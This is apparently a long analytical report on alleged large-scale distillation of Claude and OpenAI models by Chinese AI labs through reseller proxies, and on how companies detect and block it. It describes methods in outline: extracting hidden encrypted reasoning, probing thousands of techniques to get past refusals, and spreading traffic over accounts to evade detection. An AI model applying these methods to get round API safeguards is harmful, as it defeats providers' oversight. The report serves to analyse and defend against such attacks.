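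Anthropic says that network mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests to make detection harder. Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat proxies as something a few Chinese labs designed for extraction, because they are mostly ordinary commerce. A reseller with thousands of customers will send mixed traffic whether or not one of them is an AI lab. The mixing would still make a lab harder to detect, so both accounts could be partly right.

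Anthropic's later findings fit Qian's description fairly well. In September Anthropic reported that many of the unrelated abuses it had investigated also went through Chinese resellers. In one case, the operators of a group of fraudulent dating apps used Claude to play invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators needed many replies and used large numbers of throwaway accounts, but they wanted their users' money, and Anthropic does not accuse them of training a model.

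Resale weakens one of the signs Anthropic uses to recognise distillation: nearly identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If a Chinese company builds a product on Claude and buys access from a reseller, the reseller may spread the company's requests over many accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing may likewise be traceable only to the reseller that runs the accounts, not to its customers.

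Shared accounts can inflate the count of exchanges attributed to a lab. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a reseller handles a million requests: 600,000 from one lab, 100,000 from a second lab and 300,000 from programmers. It spreads them evenly over 1,000 accounts, so each account carries a mix of all three. If Anthropic links the accounts to the first lab and counts everything on them, it will report a million exchanges, two thirds more than the lab sent. To get the right figure, it has to sort the individual requests.

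Something similar happened in the Alibaba case, where some of the accounts, apparently in the second pool, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic concluded that various organisations often use the same proxy networks. Anthropic can apparently sort at least some of the traffic by customer, since it could not otherwise have noticed the other two companies. The instruction that Alibaba allegedly added to every request would help identify its requests, because it reaches Anthropic whichever account the reseller uses. But if Alibaba's engineers also used Claude for ordinary work through the same reseller, those requests would lack the instruction and be harder to distinguish from other customers' requests.

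The finding also counts against the idea that Alibaba built the second pool for itself, because a company would be unlikely to let two competitors use its own secret network. A reseller would welcome them as customers.

### Buying Claude's answers second-hand

A lab that buys a reseller's logs can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. Anthropic says SenseTime did this, using transcripts from data vendors in its training data. Companies whose apps or routing services gave people access to Claude had allegedly recorded these conversations and sold them.

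Anthropic's records would show such exchanges only as the original customers' requests, with no trace of the sale, and banning the accounts afterwards would not get the text back. Anthropic probably learned of the purchases because SenseTime was also using Claude to write the software that processed the data. A buyer careful enough to avoid this would have left no evidence for Anthropic to find. Anthropic's totals could therefore leave out much of the Claude text that Chinese labs have trained on, even if they also include other customers' requests.

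A developer that buys logs cannot choose the questions or ask for written-out reasoning, as Alibaba allegedly did, and it has to trust the seller about which model gave the answers. A lab that owns the reseller avoids the last problem. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of setting up such a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training.

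That suspicion is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Customers in China can buy Chinese models directly, so a reseller has little to gain by offering them, and selling MiniMax's models could have revealed who owned the company. MiniMax might simply have wanted the income. Anthropic does not say how it traced the ownership, and it does not report finding the service's logs in MiniMax's training data. If Anthropic is right about the motive, though, the arrangement was clever, because customers paid MiniMax while producing its training data.

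### Could identity checks or penalties end the trade?

Uren doubts that the US government can do much about the market. He argues that distillation is a by-product of the market and that the money comes from a wide range of people who want to use Claude. Unless a restriction cut off everyone, these people would still be willing to pay and someone would still be willing to supply them.

The evidence since July mostly supports him. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Cheng found resellers paying people in Indonesia between about $1 and $3 to open accounts, buy subscriptions and complete the checks for strangers. Some of the brokers had previously arranged the same service for customers of cryptocurrency exchanges. In November, one price-tracking site listed 17 in-stock offers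 of help with Claude's identity checks, starting at 65 yuan, or about $10. IANS describes another way around the checks: resellers set up shell companies abroad and sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business.

Still, if Anthropic checked every account, collecting free credits would no longer be profitable, because verification costs $10 per account, twice the value of a new account's credit. The same $10 adds little to the cost of a $200 subscription. Bans probably reduce resellers' profits more. By the earlier arithmetic, a reseller that has spent $210 on a verified subscription needs its customers to use $1,400 worth of tokens to break even. It has a month to reach that figure if the account survives, but only a week if Anthropic closes the account after seven days and keeps the fee.

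Customers bear some of this cost. One seller warned in its listing that Claude could ban an account immediately after it passed the check, with no refund. Macheng Shen, an AI researcher who had already lost two accounts, paid about $190 for another and was never able to log in. Liu has added three Gemini accounts and might spend the money on Gemini the next time he loses a Claude account.

Uren is therefore probably right that the market will survive, but Anthropic can make distillation harder without abolishing it. A programmer can get by with one working account, while the Alibaba campaign used more than 3,500 in a day at its peak, and a lab working at that scale has to replace accounts constantly if they don't last. However, a lab has more money than a programmer, and as long as programmers keep using resellers, it can buy the resulting logs.

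Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) are more optimistic than Uren. In a second Lawfare article, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that Washington has the tools to pursue the resellers. Many resellers advertise openly, so their services are easy to find, but the people behind them are harder to trace. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who did not disclose their identities, and four had already closed. US authorities would have a better chance against the shell companies, especially those registered in the United States, because these companies have to put a name on a contract.

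Penalizing the labs would avoid the problem that resellers are easily replaced. Alibaba cannot close and reopen under another name, and it has American investors and operations in the United States. Uren agrees that action against named companies looks more promising, though he expects the Trump administration to prioritize trade relations with Beijing. Penalties would also depend on showing which company was behind the traffic. A lab could say that the requests came from another of the reseller's customers, or that it bought the transcripts from a vendor without asking where they came from.

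## Whether any alarm went off

Hoefer's claim that the campaign tripped no alarms was already wrong when he published it. Anthropic dated its letter June 10, five days after the end of the period it covers. By then it had found almost 25,000 accounts, counted their exchanges and decided which organisation was responsible, so something must have alerted it. A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Anthropic may have detected the campaign late, or detected it promptly without stopping much of it.

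An alarm can respond to the text of one request, to the behaviour of one account, or to a pattern across many accounts. From what Anthropic has published about the Alibaba campaign, checking individual accounts was probably the least useful of the three.

### Single requests and single accounts

Most requests in a distillation campaign look ordinary, because a developer who wants training examples in programming asks programming questions. The main exception is requests for the model to write out its reasoning. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, treats collecting these reasoning traces as one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. In February Anthropic said its existing defences included detecting attempts to elicit such reasoning.

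Two months later, Alibaba's operators allegedly began adding the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. In theory, this should have been one of the easier campaigns to catch, but Anthropic has not said how its detector performed. It may have missed the instruction, or it may have flagged the requests without enough confidence to block them. Many legitimate customers, such as maths teachers, also ask Claude to show its working, and blocking every such request would block theirs too.

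The obvious thing to check in a single account is the number of requests. No sensible limit would stop a customer who sends 26 a day, the letter's average if every account was active throughout. The average on the campaign's busiest day was about 850, far more than most people would type. But a programmer's software can send 50 requests during one repair job, as in the earlier illustration, so 17 such jobs would bring the total to 850.

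Other campaigns were even less conspicuous. Anthropic says Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a July case in which more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI's models 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern. The table compares these cases, using OpenAI's figures for the last row and Anthropic's for the others.

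| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, the letter | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 | 850 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot AI, relayed requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 | 6 |
| OpenAI's July case | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI counted only the requests that matched the pattern, so those users may have sent many others. Still, a volume limit low enough to catch accounts like these would also catch most paying customers.

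Averages can also hide large differences between accounts. If a tenth of the accounts in the letter had carried nine tenths of the traffic, those 2,500 accounts would each have sent about 230 requests a day, and the remaining 22,500 about three each. A volume limit might catch some of the busy accounts but would miss the quiet ones.

How long the accounts lasted matters just as much. The accounts in the letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If a typical account survived for a week, it sent about 165 a day. At the peak rate of 850 a day, it would have sent all 1,150 in less than a day and a half. So the average of 26 a day fits a campaign that looked like ordinary use for six weeks, but it also fits one in which Anthropic kept catching busy accounts and the operators kept replacing them. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how long the accounts lasted.

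### Patterns across accounts

Anthropic says it uses "behavioral fingerprinting", tools for finding coordinated activity, and classifiers that automatically label traffic as suspicious or ordinary. It has described these only in outline, but the basic method is to look for features that many accounts share and that unrelated customers would be unlikely to share by chance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one ordinary account in a million begins its requests with a particular odd sentence. Among 10 million accounts, we would expect about ten to do so. If 5,000 do, coincidence can't explain it, even if none of them sends more than a few requests a day.

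Thousands of strangers may innocently send Claude identical text, because everyone who uses the same coding tool sends that tool's standing instructions. They would be unlikely to share payment methods and a timetable as well, as the accounts in the DeepSeek case did. Resellers make innocent use harder to distinguish from coordinated extraction, since they also spread one customer's requests over many accounts.

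Once a company has found one suspicious pattern, it can use it to find others. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that in OpenAI's July case, investigators then found related patterns among more than 15,000 users, nearly four times as many as had sent the original 16,000 requests. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot AI but could not tell whether everyone in the wider cluster was working for the same actor. A company can therefore be sure that something is wrong well before it knows who is responsible, and it may never find out who was behind every account.

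#### The cost of false alarms

The main difficulty is that fraudulent accounts are rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 25,000, which matches the letter.) The detector flags

$$0.95 \times 25{,}000 = 23{,}750 \text{ fraudulent accounts}$$

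and

$$0.01 \times 9{,}975{,}000 = 99{,}750 \text{ innocent ones}.$$

Only 19 per cent of the flagged accounts are fraudulent, although the detector wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent customers. If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban about four honest customers for each fraudulent one, but if it did nothing, a columnist could fairly complain that it had ignored an alarm.

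The company can flag fewer innocent customers by making the detector more selective. If it cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and still catches as many fraudulent accounts, it flags about 10,000 innocent customers, and 70 per cent of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. Alternatively, it can run a second check on the accounts that the original detector flagged. If the second check has the same error rates as the original detector, about 22,560 fraudulent accounts and 1,000 innocent ones remain flagged.

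That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and in practice they may not. A programmer in Shanghai who buys access from a reseller might share a payment method with hundreds of other accounts and also send a great many coding requests. Both checks could flag the programmer's account, although the programmer is not training a model. (Anthropic would be entitled to close it anyway, because it does not offer Claude in China, but it would be wrong to count the traffic as distillation.)

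These errors give Anthropic a reason to investigate before it acts. In September it said that it tries to attribute suspicious proxy traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts individually, so that it can act against the whole operation. Waiting also avoids tipping off the operators, who can work out what gave them away if they lose accounts one at a time, but it lets them keep collecting answers in the meantime. If a campaign ran for weeks, Anthropic could therefore have missed it or been watching it.

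### When Anthropic noticed

Anthropic had caught at least one large campaign in progress before the Alibaba case. In February it said it had detected MiniMax's active campaign before the company released the model it was training. This gave Anthropic what it called "unprecedented visibility" into the process, from data collection to launch.

That phrase suggests that Anthropic may have left some accounts open to watch them, although it could also have reconstructed events from its logs. Anthropic does not say when it closed the accounts, or how many of the 13 million exchanges had taken place when it noticed. Still, the MiniMax case makes it hard to believe that Anthropic had no means of responding two months later to a campaign twice the size.

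The strongest evidence of an alarm in the Alibaba case is the ban on the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which Anthropic must have identified as a group to ban them together. The operators had a second pool ready, so they apparently expected to lose accounts. But Anthropic gives no date for the ban. If it came in May, an alarm went off during the weeks Hoefer wrote about. If it came in late June or July, it shows only that Anthropic acted after it wrote to the senators.

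A ban often stops an operator only briefly. In another case in the September report, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that let life scientists use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried its traffic. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic evidently kept following the operator, yet the service's customers continued to reach Claude.

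Anthropic had discovered the Alibaba campaign by the time it wrote the letter. The letter came only five days after the end of the count, according to the dates Freifeld reports. That is very little time to notice a campaign, trace 25,000 accounts, attribute them to Alibaba's AI lab and draft a letter to the Senate. Anthropic had probably noticed at least part of the campaign by the end of May, and perhaps some weeks earlier.

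Anthropic has not published the date it first detected the activity, and a difference of a few weeks would greatly change how much of it went unnoticed. If the operators sent exchanges at a steady rate, they had made about 5.8 million of the letter's 28.8 million by the end of April and 25.6 million by the end of May. If the first alarm went off on May 1, four fifths of the exchanges took place after Anthropic knew something was wrong. Anthropic would have missed almost nine tenths of them as they happened if the alarm came on June 1.

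Anthropic says that it blocks a request and bans the associated accounts when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign. It has not said how often it did so in April and May, so we cannot tell how many of the 28.8 million exchanges gave the operators a usable answer.

OpenAI has disclosed more about its own case. The activity began at a low volume on July 1, rose sharply on July 24 and 25, and was over by July 28. OpenAI stopped it about four weeks after it began but within three days of the surge. These dates suggest that the surge led OpenAI to notice the operators, although the reports do not say when it first did. This doesn't show that OpenAI has better alarms than Anthropic, because a sudden burst of similar requests is easier to notice than a steady flow.

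Large AI companies seem to deal with such alarms all the time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI said publicly in November that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week over unauthorised distillation. The harder problem is deciding which accounts belong together and acting before their operators have collected what they need.

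Anthropic is open to a more serious criticism than Hoefer's, though he could not have made it in July. Anthropic's September count runs to the end of July, so the Alibaba traffic apparently continued for weeks after the company had described the campaign to two senators. By then Anthropic had attributed the operators' accounts and had good reason to stop them. If the traffic also grew over the summer, as seems likely, the failure had more to do with enforcement than with detection. The claim that the campaign "tripped no alarms" is therefore wrong about the campaign as a whole. It may be right about the first few weeks, but nobody outside Anthropic has the evidence to show it.

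### Fable 5 and the dispute over hidden safeguards

Anthropic strengthened its distillation classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, too late to affect the campaign described in the letter. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, the operators used earlier Claude models, and Fable 5 came out after the period the letter covers.

Some press accounts describe Fable 5's defences as secret sabotage. Techzine writes that the model conceals how it reached an answer and is deliberately unhelpful when it faces a distillation attempt. Punto Informatico says that Anthropic hid its anti-distillation safeguards until developers protested. If these accounts were right, they would matter for Hoefer's claim, because an outsider could mistake a hidden defence for no defence.

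But both sites appear to have confused two sets of safeguards. The hidden ones applied to what Anthropic called "frontier LLM development", meaning requests for help with building advanced language models. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's statement to WIRED, which uses that phrase and does not mention distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says that when Fable 5 detected possible distillation, it passed the request to an Opus model and told the user, as it did for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The essay uses this open approach to argue against the hidden one, so its author had no reason to overstate Anthropic's transparency.

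The two subjects overlap a little, because Anthropic also accuses Alibaba's staff of using Claude in their own AI research, a kind of use the hidden safeguards might have hindered.

Developers had good reason to object to the original policy, under which Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on flagged requests without telling the customer. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the question was hard, the model was weak or Anthropic had intervened. The essay also argues that the line between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, is very blurred, and that Anthropic's filters had often flagged harmless requests. Anthropic apologised within days and said it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

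Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguards applies equally to distillation. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so the safeguard has to be very robust. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms.

The September report includes an example of such probing. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique for getting at its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked. Each refusal also helped the lab by showing which technique to abandon. But 12,000 unusual requests are conspicuous, and Anthropic evidently noticed them at some point, since it later described them.

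### Protecting the reasoning

Companies can also make their models' answers less useful to a developer who collects them, which works even when the collection goes undetected. Anthropic said in February that it was working on safeguards of this kind that would not make Claude worse for honest customers.

The simplest example is summarising Claude's reasoning, so that the customer sees a short account of how Claude approached the problem while the full trace stays hidden. As the Alibaba case shows, operators can respond by asking Claude to write out fresh reasoning in its visible answer. They can also try to extract the hidden trace. Anthropic's API gives customers the trace in encrypted form, so that their software can send it back with the next message and Claude can continue from where it was. Customers cannot read the encrypted text, but some operators found ways to make a model output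 it in readable form.

In early July, academic researchers showed that this was a general weakness by recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. Tom's Hardware described their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could not repeat their attacks. This is independent evidence that alarms on single requests were letting some extraction through at all three companies while, according to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators were still active.

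Anthropic has since introduced a restriction called preserved thinking. When a customer sends back Claude's encrypted reasoning, it checks that the earlier part of the conversation is unchanged, since rewriting that part is a common way to get Claude to reveal the reasoning. Anthropic's developer help page *Preserved thinking* says that the restriction at first covered only API accounts created on or after August 31, because the company saw most distillation-related abuse in new accounts. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account. On several recent models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again, which makes it harder for operators to keep using old transcripts after a ban.

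This also affects ordinary developers. Many programs shorten long conversations by replacing earlier messages with a summary, or change the tools available to Claude partway through a job, and these programs may now receive an error message. Their developers can discard the encrypted reasoning instead, but Claude then has to continue without it, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of tokens it writes. Customers who use only Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

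### How well the new defences work

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that the new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 per cent. The company was measuring reasoning tokens, and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes it as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them.

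That is a large fall, but the range is wide. If operators had been extracting a billion tokens of reasoning a week, they would still get 100 million at the lower end of Anthropic's estimate and only 10 million at the upper end. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, which Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, accurately calls "suspected" extraction. If some operators have switched to a method that Anthropic hasn't spotted, the new total will omit their tokens and make the defences look better than they are. The measure also leaves out final answers, which a developer can still use for training.

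Speed may be the more important improvement. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French account of the post, reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins. In two hours, Alibaba's operators would have made about 53,000 exchanges at the average rate in the letter, and only 250,000 at the peak rate. Anthropic has not said how often it acts this quickly, and operators with spare accounts can start again. But a lab that has to restart every few hours will find it much harder to collect tens of millions of answers.

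The new system relies on two classifiers that work in sequence to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic gives its rate of false alarms as less than 0.1 per cent, which would be very good if it refers to accounts. If it refers to requests, heavy users have more to worry about. At exactly 0.1 per cent, and with errors falling at random, a developer whose software sends 1,000 innocent requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm:

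$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Such errors may now cost the customer money. Since September 24, according to KultureGeek, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, provided the filter's error rate is below 0.1 per cent. The charge is meant to make repeated probing expensive, for example for a lab that sends 12,000 experimental requests.

Anthropic is also giving up income by turning away suspicious traffic. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has refused trillions of tokens. This suggests that many of the operators were paying for their use, whatever names were on their accounts. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to tolerate such traffic, although there is no evidence that this delayed its response to Alibaba.

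OpenAI has published the most precise figures on protected reasoning, its term for the traces it withholds. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers, adapting to the system's responses, tried to recover the reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI used six attacking models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. When the attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 per cent against the first system to 0.9 per cent against the second.

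If the rates for earlier requests applied to each of the 16,000 requests in OpenAI's July case, the operators would have obtained about 8,640 traces under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. Thirty-two traces are too few to train much of a model, but an average can mislead because attempts differ. The lab that tested 12,000 techniques on Claude needed only a few that kept working when it repeated them at scale, whatever its average rate of success. The 0.2 per cent rate is reassuring only if OpenAI notices the successful attempts and closes the gap before anyone can exploit it.

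Operators can also turn to a less protected model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered easier targets. A lab can also buy other people's conversations with Claude, which may not set off any alarm. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct collection.

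## What US agencies, other AI companies and the accused say

Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed the figure of 28.8 million exchanges. Three US agencies also accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude, but they date this to late 2025, months before the campaign described in Anthropic's letter. OpenAI has described similar conduct by people it links to another company, Moonshot AI.

### The joint advisory of September 8

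In joint advisory AA26-251A, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting data from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The agencies say these companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024.

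The agencies say little about Alibaba. They say it distilled "Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, and GPT-5" in late 2025 to make its own models better at software engineering, customer-service dialogue, and image and character creation. They add that it wanted help combining reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and distillation. Of these aims, only software engineering is also listed as a target in Anthropic's letter. The agencies do not say how many exchanges or accounts Alibaba used.

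The agencies could have included Anthropic's count in the advisory, since the letter had reached White House officials three months earlier. Perhaps they had not checked it, or their own information on Alibaba ended in 2025. The advisory does not corroborate the figure of 28.8 million queries, but it makes the accusation somewhat more plausible, because a company that distilled Claude in 2025 might well do it again on a larger scale.

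If the agencies are right about the date, Anthropic may have missed Alibaba's earlier activity, or noticed it without being able to tell who was responsible. Alibaba was not among the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026. The earlier activity would be a more plausible case of undetected extraction than the campaign Hoefer wrote about, though it may also have been much smaller and therefore easier to miss.

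#### Did the agencies have evidence of their own?

The FBI can compel banks and cloud companies to hand over records, and the NSA intercepts foreign communications, so the agencies could know things that Anthropic does not. But they don't explain how they reached their findings about Alibaba.

In their advisory, the agencies repeat two details from Anthropic's February post, that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours and that DeepSeek had models narrate the reasoning behind finished answers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies cite industry disclosures for the claim that proxy networks run tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once.

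The government has also tended to accuse companies that Anthropic had already named. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* describes a State Department cable, sent after the White House memo in April, that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The agencies added Alibaba in September, after the letter.

Other parts of the advisory cannot have come from Anthropic's logs. Anthropic does not see requests to GPT, Gemini or Grok, and it did not accuse StepFun in February. SecureWorld reports that the agencies say StepFun used pools of employees' accounts and balanced the load between them. The agencies' other sources could be other AI companies, their own intelligence or both.

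The lists of models contain mistakes. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The dozen include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September, so DeepSeek could not have used either by the middle of the year. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list existed. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but mid-2025 would still be too early for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

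Their list for Moonshot AI has different problems. It counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana" separately, although the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets others build on it, so training on its outputs is not unauthorised distillation. The agencies may have collected some of these names from documents or software that mentioned them, which would show that a company used the models but not necessarily that it trained on their answers.

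None of these errors concerns Alibaba or shows that the main accusation is wrong. But they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully against release dates, so we should treat "late 2025" as approximate too.

#### The "core" of Chinese AI, and what Beijing knew

The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak, because we can learn little about the rest of a company's work from the number of requests it sends. DeepSeek, for example, reported that it first trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Ten billion tokens of distilled answers would be less than a thousandth of that. The agencies could still be right, because a small quantity of good examples late in training can have a large effect. To show this, they would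 have to compare these models with similar ones trained without answers from American models.

The US agencies are more cautious about Beijing, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they are using "likely" as US intelligence analysts usually do, it means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence for this judgement. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stresses that they allege awareness, not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further and says that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the distillation.

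Some official awareness is plausible, since Reuters later reported that Chinese developers had asked their regulator what was allowed. But a regulator can know that companies distil foreign models without knowing that one of them is using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it.

#### Advice to degrade answers secretly

The agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by giving less reasoning. According to SecureWorld, they want companies to do this without telling the account holder, who could otherwise switch to another route, but to inform legitimate safety researchers. Anthropic had apologised in June for a similar hidden safeguard.

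The Next Web objects that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers with no way of knowing. This objection is serious because even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest customers than fraudulent ones, and customers who don't know they were flagged can't appeal, as they could if they lost their accounts.

### OpenAI's case against people linked to Moonshot

On September 30, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, its account of the 16,000 suspicious requests in July. It linked only a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI and was unsure about the rest.

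OpenAI described the activity as "consistent with" adversarial distillation, which leaves open whether anybody trained a model on the results. It also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate, identify the models involved or say how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot.

Outsiders also have little basis for judging OpenAI's attribution. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence for it in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic did say in February what kind of evidence had led it to Moonshot.

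The best corroboration is that OpenAI and Anthropic, each looking at traffic on its own service, reported the same unusual behaviour and connected it with Moonshot, a Chinese developer. OpenAI says the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got a model to reveal it in another. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of doing the same sort of thing with Claude. This is good evidence that the practice exists, and reasonable evidence of a link to Moonshot.

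It is much weaker evidence about Alibaba. Anthropic says Alibaba's operators used a different method, asking Claude to write out fresh reasoning in its visible replies. The scale also differed. At the average rate in the letter, the operators would have made 16,000 exchanges in 36 minutes.

OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google's threat intelligence team documented attempts to extract abilities from Gemini, as Just Security recounts. Both disclosures came before the campaign described in the letter began, so they don't help confirm the accusation against Alibaba either.

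OpenAI could provide better corroboration. The agencies say that Alibaba distilled GPT-5 as well as Claude, so OpenAI should have the requests in its logs. If it found accounts there that it could trace to Alibaba by its own methods, the case would depend less heavily on Anthropic.

### Why shared information makes the accounts less independent

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to tell each other about distillation attempts that break their terms, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). OpenAI also passed its July findings to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. Sharing findings is sensible because operators can spread a campaign over several companies' models, but it also means that two accusations may rest on the same investigation.

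Suppose Anthropic traces a payment card to Alibaba and gives the details to OpenAI. OpenAI finds the same card on 300 of its own accounts, and both companies tell the FBI that Alibaba is distilling their models. The FBI may then publish a report of its own. OpenAI's 300 accounts are new evidence that somebody used the card on a second service, but all three accusations against Alibaba depend on Anthropic having traced the card correctly.

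It is unclear how much information American AI companies have shared with each other. Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make sharing harder, and one of its requests to Congress was for help with this. If Anthropic is right, the companies' attributions may be more independent than their agreement with each other suggests.

### What the accused have said

Alibaba does not seem to have answered the accusation in public. It had no comment for Bloomberg in June and had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when that paper covered the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). After the advisory, The Next Web reported that none of the six companies had responded to requests for comment. Anthropic published its higher count two days later (Jayaprakash, 2026, for Reuters), and neither Alibaba nor Qwen appears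 to have issued a statement since.

Alibaba's silence is weak evidence, because with penalties under discussion in Washington, lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing whether the accusation was true or false. Still, a false accusation would be fairly easy to deny. Alibaba could say that its staff had not used Claude, or that it had not trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's answers. It has apparently said neither, so Anthropic's is the only detailed account of what happened.

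Moonshot AI has denied part of the case against it. In July, after the White House accused it of distilling Anthropic's models, the company said its newest model, Kimi K3, was not the product of distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's September post does not refute the denial. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, more than a week before the 16,000 requests, so those requests cannot have helped train that version. The low-volume activity from July 1 could have contributed in principle, but there was little time left to use it.

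A study described in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* is harder for Moonshot to explain. When researchers gave Kimi K3 one per cent of a passage of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, Kimi K3's reasoning and final answer shifted noticeably towards Claude's style and vocabulary. The researchers also found that some passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were up to about a million times easier to extract from Kimi K3 than from the next closest model. This would be surprising if Kimi K3 had never trained on such text. But Moonshot could have got the text from a reseller's logs or from collections circulating online, and the study is not direct evidence about Alibaba.

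### Beijing's replies

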